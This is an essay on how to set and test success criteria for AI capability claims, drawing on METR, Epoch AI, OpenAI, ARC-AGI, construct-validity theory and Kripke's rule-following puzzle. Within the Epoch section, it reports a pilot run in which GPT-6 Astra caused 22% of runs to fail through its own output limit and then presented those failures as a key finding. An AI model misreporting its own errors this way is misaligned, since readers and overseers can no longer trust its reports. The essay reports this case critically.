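Long tasks require a high success rate at each step, because one failed step can make the whole task fail. If a task has ten independent steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 35% of the time. To complete the whole task 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than this.

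The formulas also assume that every task is equally hard for the model, which is seldom true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its average success rate is still 50%. But in four attempts it would succeed at least once on 65% of the tasks and every time on 35%, whereas the formulas give 94% and 6%. Evaluators cannot work out these figures from the average, so they need to run each task repeatedly.

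### Working out the level from the cost of failure

Suppose a job takes a person two hours. A firm gives it to an agent first, someone spends 15 minutes checking the result, and a person does the job from scratch if the agent failed. The expected human time is 0.25 + 2(1 − *p*) hours, where *p* is the agent's success rate, which is less than two hours when *p* is above 12.5%. If checking takes an hour, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to save time. If nobody checks and each failure takes 20 hours to fix, the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time.

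An agent with a 50% success rate is therefore useful to the first firm but a liability to the last. The success rate needed to say that a model can do a job depends on the use, so an evaluator who makes that claim should state the rate required and the use that justifies it.

### METR's time horizon

METR reports ability as a length of time. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

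The curve has the same S shape as the one used in educational testing:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for a stricter level, the evaluator sets the left side to that level and solves for *t*. At 80%, the answer is *h* × 2^(−ln 4/β). If, for illustration, a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth as long, based on the same results.

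At 99%, the same curve gives 36 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success levels to grow at a rate similar to those at 50% and 80%, since those two trends are very similar. If so, a forecaster could estimate how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but a buyer who needs 99% reliability today would still have no measured horizon to use.

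GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled roughly every four months since 2023. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The estimates for strong models are uncertain because few of the tasks are hard enough for them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

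### Which people set the standard

A "two-hour task" takes two hours for particular people working under particular conditions. The people METR times are contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as possible. It has also paid them extra for speed or success. Without such an incentive, people may give up early or work carelessly.

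For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Leaving out failed attempts can make a task look easier than it is. If four people finish in two hours and six give up, the task still counts as a two-hour task.

The contractors, like the agents, also lack background knowledge of the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced member of the team might need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a full day of that person's work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much of the work in a normal job is messy.

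Even with data on human performance, someone has to decide which people a model must match. The average of a random group is a reasonable standard for "does this as well as most people", but it is far too low for surgery, which most people cannot do. The best expert is too high a standard for most purposes, since firms employ accountants who are not the best in the country. An employer mainly wants to know whether the work would be acceptable from an employee. Even that standard may correspond to a score below 100%, as when project maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that had already been merged.

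### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI used the employee standard to test whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

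In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded models' work with rubrics based on what it expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet most of a rubric's requirements and still mislead its readers.

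Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre, so the same work can meet one human standard without meeting another.

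These results are good evidence that Epoch couldn't leave the tasks to the models without supervision. They are weaker evidence about how models compare with new employees, whose first drafts also need corrections and who normally get feedback. Grading new hires on one attempt without help would make that comparison possible. Epoch also accepts imperfect reliability when someone checks the output. It removed a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try "most of the time", and Epoch now partly automates that step.

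### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of having an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw GPT-6 Astra as the intern he had wanted.

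The definition specifies the kind of work and its length, but not a success rate or a limit on how much direction a person may give. OpenAI's evidence came from tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

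A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

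These figures support OpenAI's claim if "can carry out" means that the system sometimes finishes such tasks with help, as many human interns do. The figures do not show that a researcher can hand over several days' work and usually get it back finished. The system completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so its success rate on much longer ones is probably lower.

The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they give agents harder ones as the agents improve. This can hold down the success rate even among tasks of the same length. OpenAI observed this shift towards longer and higher-level tasks. Giving a fixed sample of tasks to every new model and to some human interns would distinguish changes in the agents from changes in the tasks.

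### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are an example of how a criterion can change over several years. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how much it already knows. In its puzzles, as in ConceptARC's, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first test, and 87.5% with much more computation. But the test was known to be vulnerable to brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, noted that programs using this method had solved nearly half of one hidden set of puzzles in a 2020 competition. The second version kept the grids but used puzzles that were harder to solve by searching through possible rules and often required several rules at once.

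ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark tests components of agentic intelligence, including exploration, which requires the system to gather information by acting. A puzzle that shows all its information at the start can't test exploration.

| Version | Human baseline | Early model score | Later model score |
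|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | individuals averaged 64% on the evaluation puzzles | under 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (early o3, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | people can solve every environment | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% standard (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% adapted (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

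The human baselines in the table measure different things. The 64% is the average individual score on the evaluation half of the puzzles in *H-ARC* (2024), in which LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on 800 of the original puzzles. But 790 of the 800 were solved by at least one person, which is a kind of pass@k for people. Similarly, a statement that people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all, so it is a poor comparison for one model's average score.

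The latest scores also depend on the set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable is ahead when both use the standard harness, and we can't use the 100% to rank the two models unless Fable is also tested with an equally suitable harness.

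### Good and bad reasons to change a test

People who are impressed by AI often complain that sceptics move the goalposts. Winning at chess once seemed to require intelligence. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, many people decided that winning required only fast search. If every success leads to a harder test, no machine can pass, and the sceptics' opinion no longer depends on what machines do.

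Sceptics can reply that they learned something about chess. Among people, strong play usually goes with a general ability to plan and learn, so it was reasonable to treat strong play as a sign of that ability. The computer showed that winning is possible without it. This is a good reply if the claim was about general intelligence, but it doesn't work against the claim that the computer could play chess, which was true however it chose its moves.

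A surprising pass is a reason to examine the test, but it doesn't prove that the test is faulty. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an ability, and a 20% chance that the test contains a shortcut that lets any model pass. A model with the ability always passes, and a model without it passes 2% of the time if there is no shortcut. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability rises to about 34%. If the evaluator then looks for a shortcut and rules one out, it rises to about 85%. A sceptic who rejects the result without looking ignores the evidence from the pass and can't find out whether a shortcut explains it.

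Finding a shortcut in a test is a good reason for revision because the shortcut would count against any system that used it. The weakness of ARC-AGI-1 had been visible since 2020, four years before o3's high score, so critics did not invent it to dismiss the score. Finding that a test omits part of an ability is also a good reason, provided that the original claim included that part. Exploration is clearly part of the ability to act in unfamiliar surroundings, but it would be odd to require it if the claim was only that a model could solve grid puzzles.

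ARC Prize also replaces its tests because models get better at them. Its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A test that models have nearly solved is of little use for measuring that gap, even if the test has no faults. Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion is coherent, but it means no single version of the test can certify general intelligence. Low scores at launch also result partly from how the designers choose tasks, so "under 1%" is a poor estimate of what models could do in general.

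Epoch's removal of the chart task has a similar effect. It keeps the study focused on work that models cannot yet do, but it lowers the average because a task that a model could pass no longer counts toward it. Anyone who wants to measure progress should count such tasks in a separate total.

Developers can also shift the criteria in their own favor by finding fault with a test only after their model has failed it. The same standard applies to them. OpenAI's complaint about SWE-bench Verified was good because it identified particular tests that rejected working code, which would be unfair to any company's model.

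### What a criterion stated in advance can do

When people choose the required level after seeing the scores, they can make almost any result look like a success or a failure. They could report an average of 65% as "does most of the work" or as "fails every task". Setting the level before seeing the scores prevents this. It also commits both sides, because a sceptic who accepted the test has to accept a pass or identify a specific fault.

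OpenAI could have made its research-intern goal easy to check by publishing a criterion such as this one in 2025:

> With the harness we give our own researchers, the system will complete at least 70 of 100 research tasks that take a skilled researcher one to three days. It will have one attempt at each, and a person may answer up to two questions. Researchers who do not know who did the work will decide whether it is acceptable. We will publish the success rate of human interns on the same tasks.

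People could still argue that 70% is too low or that two questions are too many, but they could do so before knowing who would benefit.

Nobody can foresee every fault in a criterion, so it should also include rules on who may revise it and on what evidence. After a revision, the evaluator should regrade the earlier models and the people who took the test, since a change that makes the test harder for a new model may make it harder for everyone. METR (2026) acknowledged that its larger set of tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and it still displays the old series beside the new one. If a model passed in March and fails the revised test in June, the evaluator should publish both results. Otherwise, a buyer who relied on the March result might think the model had got worse.

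## Testing whether the scores measure the named ability

Even when a reasoning test has sound items and a careful grader, a language model's passing score may measure something other than reasoning, such as general knowledge or skill at multiple-choice questions. Evaluators check for this by comparing the scores with those on other tests. Psychologists disagree about how much such comparisons can prove because they disagree about what it means to measure something that nobody can observe.

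### Three accounts of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the set of relations it should have to tasks and to other constructs. A network for reasoning might include the claims that good reasoners solve logic puzzles, usually have a good working memory, and are no kinder than other people. A test measures reasoning to the extent that its scores show these relations. Evaluators can check for them without knowing what happens inside the test-taker, and the data can also show that the network is wrong.

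Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a property of how test scores are interpreted or used, not of the test itself, and each interpretation or use needs an argument to support it. An arithmetic score may justify moving a child to a harder class without justifying a claim about the child's intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts this account and repeats Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails. Evaluators who follow this account look for the weakest step in the argument, whether they use the scores to describe an ability or to make a decision.

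*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the liquid expand. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it doesn't measure reading ability, since teaching a child to read doesn't change their shoe size. The causal definition rules out shoe size directly, whereas someone who relies on correlations has to notice that the correlation disappears among children of the same age.

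### Using a theory of human abilities

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues for nomological networks in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. The causal account requires reasoning to exist as an attribute inside a model, and it is unclear what that would mean or how anyone would show it. The argument-based account avoids this problem but gives little help in defining reasoning, which is the hard part when people disagree about what the word means.

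Freiesleben's example of a network is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It has three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top that explains why the broad abilities tend to go together. An evaluator who adopts it would work in four steps:

1. Write down the network. Reasoning includes continuing sequences (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...), judging syllogisms and planning. It should go with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
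2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, and check across many models whether it has the expected relations to the other abilities.
4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Starting from a theory of human abilities makes sense because readers will understand "reasoning" as they do when they talk about people. Someone who hears that a model reasons well will also expect it to keep track of a long problem. That expectation is reasonable if the models' scores on different abilities are related in the way the theory predicts for people.

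There is some evidence that language models' scores don't fit the human pattern of abilities well. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an attempt by Ilić and Gignac to sort benchmark scores from 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They could not get an acceptable fit. The scores instead fit a structure with one general factor behind every test, plus a mixture of literacy and specialist knowledge. The benchmarks were not designed for this purpose, so the tests could be to blame for Freiesleben, who thinks evaluators should often doubt the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmark design is immature, but an evaluator who keeps rebuilding the tests until they show the human pattern will eventually find it, whether or not it is true of the models. Evaluators should therefore try revised tests on a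 new set of models.

### What defenders of the other accounts can reply

Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them, so a defender of the argument-based account can treat the network as one premise among several. A firm can't determine from the network alone whether a reasoning score justifies letting a model file tax returns. On this point the two accounts complement each other more than they compete. Freiesleben agrees that the argument-based tradition will have more to offer once attention turns to legal and ethical uses of scores, and takes that approach in the paper with Zezulka.

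The causal account raises a more fundamental objection. Borsboom and colleagues insist that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and the shoe-size example shows why. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would normally produce correlations, so a test that fails to show them is doubtful on either account. Missing correlations are therefore useful grounds for rejecting a test, but finding the expected ones doesn't answer the objection. Freiesleben accepts this and claims only that a good fit partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology.

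Borsboom also doubts that a network can identify a single construct, since several constructs might have the same relations. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because few people will take dozens of tests, while a model can take as many as the evaluator wants. More tests would help, but the evaluator also needs many models that differ in informative ways, and those are harder to get.

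A defender of the causal account could also look inside the models. Interpretability research tries to identify the computations that produce a network's output. Freiesleben considers the results too narrow so far, because they mostly concern things like the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. A component that affects reasoning in general would be more persuasive. Suppose that when researchers weaken it, the model gets worse at syllogisms, sequences and planning but not at spelling or recalling facts, and that the scores recover when they restore it. This would be good evidence that something in that model produces its performance on all three reasoning tasks.

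Showing that a reasoning component affects one model's score would not quite satisfy Borsboom's definition, which concerns differences between test-takers. Two models might have equally good reasoning components, and one might still score higher because it copes better with long questions. Researchers would need to intervene on the component in several models and show that differences in its strength account for the gaps in their scores. Inferring a process within one model from differences between models is also unsafe. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that an attribute which explains differences between individuals need not describe a process within any one of them.

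### Two tests each of two abilities

Suppose an evaluator gives many models two mathematics tests and two reading tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, a model's score on one mathematics test predicts its reading scores as well as it predicts its other mathematics score. These correlations are convergent evidence that the tests measure something in common, but they give no reason to treat mathematics and reading as separate abilities. If the correlations are instead 0.8 between tests of the same subject and 0.4 between tests of different subjects, the mathematics tests share something that the reading tests lack. This discriminant evidence gives some reason to treat the two as separate abilities.

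The latent factor model expresses the same idea as a formula:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* lists one model's test scores, and *f* lists its levels on the unobserved abilities, or factors. *L* is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and *e* is whatever affects one test alone, such as a confusing instruction. In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates every loading. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, for example by requiring that the mathematics tests do not depend directly on reading.

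For the four tests, put scores and factors on a scale with variance 1, and let each test have the same loading λ on its own ability and none on the other. If φ is the correlation between the two abilities, then

correlation within an ability = λ²

correlation across abilities = λ²φ

In both cases λ² is 0.8, so the ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each test. When the correlation between tests of different abilities is also 0.8, φ is 1 and the two factors are statistically the same. When it is 0.4, φ is 0.5, so the abilities are related but distinct.

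Neither pattern is conclusive. Mathematics and reading might be separate abilities that every developer happens to have improved together, in which case training a model only on mathematics would raise its mathematics scores but not its reading scores. The pattern with 0.4 could come from the test format rather than ability if both mathematics tests are multiple-choice and both reading tests ask for essays. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting such format effects by testing every ability with every method. With one multiple-choice test and one written-answer test of each ability, the evaluator can see whether scores correlate more strongly within a subject or within a format.

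Correlations are also imprecise when few models are tested. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.72, and a measured 0.8 with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.92. These ranges overlap, so the difference between the two measurements might be chance. With 100 models, the ranges shrink to about 0.22 to 0.55 and 0.72 to 0.86. These figures assume that the models are independent, which they seldom are.

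### Size, training data and ancestry

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so in a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, scores on almost any two tests will correlate. Training data also makes scores correlate, because a developer who adds more mathematics often adds more code and science too. Many public models are further-trained copies of the same few originals, so a sample of 100 may contain only about ten independent cases.

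An evaluator who knows the models' sizes can remove the part of a correlation that size explains. For two tests A and B and size S, the remaining (partial) correlation is

(*r*_AB − *r*_AS *r*_BS) / √((1 − *r*_AS²)(1 − *r*_BS²))

Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.7 with model size. If size were the only link between mathematics and reading, a mathematics test and a reading test would have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and controlling for size would reduce it to zero. The correlation of 0.8 between the two mathematics tests would fall only to about 0.61. Among models of equal size, one mathematics score would therefore still help predict the other, but not the reading score.

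Controlling for model size tests only whether models of the same size that are good at one thing are also good at another. If a larger model really is better at mathematics, its size helps explain that ability and is no reason to doubt it.

### A factor model that includes size

Kearns (February 2026) included each language model's size in the factor model. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BBH benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

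Kearns's "structured capabilities model" lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, plus a part that size does not explain. It also transforms the scores so that success can follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. Kearns fitted versions with and without each of these features, using five factors in every version.

In the plain version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and Kearns considers it a stand-in for size. In the full version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Transforming the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because the thesis's version with transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns instead credits the inclusion of size with exposing the dominant factor as illusory. Size also explained only 47% of the differences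 between models on that factor, so more than half of what the factor captured was something else.

Adding size improved the statistical model's fit on AIC and BIC, which weigh how likely the model makes the data against how many parameters it uses. The fit was slightly worse on measures of how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations, though all four versions passed the usual thresholds.

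Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and using the lower-scoring 80% of language models to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method that assumes no measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of 19 tasks, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The experiment is good evidence that other test scores predict better than size does, but weak evidence that the structured model predicts better than the existing method.

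Kearns's analysis does not correct for common ancestry among models, although anyone could submit a modified copy of an existing model to the leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove near-duplicates. Kearns's 4,395 models therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

### A study of 56 benchmarks

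In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to a much wider range of benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models.

They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four barely separated the models, and four seemed to depend on whether a model gave its answer in the expected format. In one of the second four, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

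Among the capability benchmarks, the results matched the pattern in which every correlation is 0.8. Except for summarisation, which was distinct, two benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly on average than two benchmarks of different capabilities. Desai and colleagues also predicted individual answers, using either one ability level for a pair of benchmarks or a separate level for each. Separate levels raised the AUROC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning tests differed from one another at least as much as from knowledge tests.

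The method can detect a distinction when there is one. Tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of not refusing harmless ones had an average correlation of −0.42, and using separate levels for the two raised the AUROC by 0.062. The makers of the over-refusal tests would expect this, because a model can do well on the refusal tests by refusing everything.

Scores from different benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed poorly. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together. But scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. So a company that reports low gender bias on one benchmark has shown little about how its model would score on another.

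BBQ is a widely used test of social bias, and the only bias benchmark that the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported when they released those models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. One study found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This is a good reason to doubt that BBQ accuracy measures bias. The study couldn't separate reasoning from knowledge, though, so it doesn't show that BBQ measures reasoning in particular.

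Desai and colleagues also report that the format of a benchmark predicted its correlations better than its concept did, especially when another model graded the answers. But all the model-graded benchmarks they compared were tests of refusal, and only one test of refusal used another format. This weakens the finding, because the effect of model grading is hard to tell apart from the effect of testing refusal.

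They allowed for the models' shared ancestry by resampling whole families of models when calculating uncertainty. This makes the margins of error more realistic, but it doesn't remove the similarities between families, and it counts Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 as separate families. They also split the models at October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth went in the same direction in both, but there were too few models to be sure.

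They acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of size or general ability. Their open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, which is a wide enough range to make scores on most capability tests correlate. Reasoning and knowledge scores might correlate less among models of similar strength, which are the ones a buyer usually chooses between. Other studies have also found that one factor dominates. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

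Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the strongest common component from every benchmark before comparing them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) did something similar for creativity. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. After the researchers removed the variance predicted by a measure of fluid reasoning, one factor still explained 76.8% of what remained. The creative tasks therefore share something that this measure doesn't capture, though it could be model size or another aspect of reasoning.

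### Writing the argument down

This evidence bears on a claim only if someone states the claim and what it depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, give the evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They developed the method for machine-learning benchmarks in general, and their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

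Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the inference that a program's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate at classifying images generally. When other researchers collected new photographs in the same way, programs did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. About a fifth of the original photographs had more than one plausible label. The scoring rule also allowed five guesses and counted an answer as right if any one of them matched the label, even when the other four were unrelated to the photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about error rates. They keep a claim about rankings, because programs that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image collections too.

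The same steps work for a language model. Suppose M scores 82% and N scores 74% on a new multiple-choice reasoning test with 600 items. The written argument might read as follows:

1. *Intended inference.* M reasons better than N. "Reasoning" here means deduction, planning and noticing when information is missing.
2. *Conditions.* Neither model has seen the items, and there are enough of them to rule out chance. The items cover all three parts of the definition. M also leads on other reasoning tests, including tests in other formats. M's lead is larger on reasoning tests than on tests of other abilities.
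3. *Evidence.* We wrote the items this month and kept them private. The lead is eight points, with a margin of about five. No item has missing information. M leads on two other multiple-choice reasoning tests but not on the one that requires written answers. M also leads by nine points on a test of general knowledge.
4. *Narrowed inference.* M does better than N on multiple-choice problems in deduction and planning. We do not claim that M is better at noticing missing information or at written reasoning, or that its advantage is specific to reasoning.

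A reader who disagrees can now say which condition they reject or which evidence they doubt. The evaluator can also see what to do next. Adding 100 items with missing information would fill the gap in coverage, and putting the same problems in both formats would show whether M's lead depends on having options to choose from. The nine-point lead in general knowledge is harder to address, because the evaluator needs to know whether models with equal knowledge still differ in reasoning. Finding out would require more than two models, and adding reasoning items won't help.

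## Applying a criterion in new circumstances

Even a carefully narrowed claim covers untested cases. If M does better than N on 600 multiple-choice problems in deduction and planning, people will expect M to do better on next month's problems too. Evaluators rely on success criteria in the same way. They check that a grader gives sensible verdicts on a sample of invoices, then use it on invoices no one has looked at. Philosophers have two well-known puzzles about what justifies going from tested cases to untested ones.

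### Two rules that fit the same sums

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) draws the first puzzle from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57

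*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she meant quus, and wants to keep using the word as before, she should answer 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus. Her past answers fit both plus and quus. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus "absolutely wild" but not logically impossible. She could say that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can then ask whether "counting" meant something different for large heaps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic even grants her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind. If she still can't find the fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

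A rule of this kind may be plausible for a language model. Some models trained on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits add such numbers almost perfectly but fail at 33 digits. Their results on a test that stops at 30 digits would fit "the model can add" and "the model can add numbers with up to 30 digits" equally well.

### Emeralds and the colour grue

Nelson Goodman's puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* is about prediction. Suppose a thing is grue if someone examines it before midnight tonight and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue." But the first predicts that an emerald dug up tomorrow will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

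Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition is complicated and mentions a time, since both depend on the words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before midnight, otherwise green) would need to mention a time to define "green".

*On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993) puts the difference between the puzzles as two questions. Goodman asks why, if all the grass we have seen so far was grue, we shouldn't expect it to stay grue. Kripke asks how I know that I didn't mean grue by "green" in the past, in which case I should now call the sky green. Goodman's puzzle is about what will happen, while Kripke's is about what our words meant and so what counts as correct.

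An evaluator can face both problems at once. Suppose a shop's bookkeeping test counts an entry as correct if it matches the invoice. The shop then starts giving store credit for returned goods, and these credits have no invoice. Testing can show how M records store credit, but the criterion doesn't define a correct entry for it, so someone has to extend the criterion before the evaluator can grade M's entries.

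In *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, Kowalenko argues that the two puzzles have a common source and need a single solution, since both change what familiar words refer to without changing any of the evidence. Kripke suspected that nobody could seriously consider Goodman's problem without considering Wittgenstein's. Even if Kowalenko and Kripke are right, the shop still has to decide what counts as correct and then find out how M performs.

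### What the replies offer an evaluator

Some philosophers say that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum, even for numbers she has never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems with this:

- Her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for any human brain to take in.
- She may be disposed to make mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, we want to say that the answer is wrong, not that she means another function.
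- A disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning plus seems to determine what she should say.

Simon Blackburn answers the first problem by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star, although it could never get there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same glass on the star, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers.

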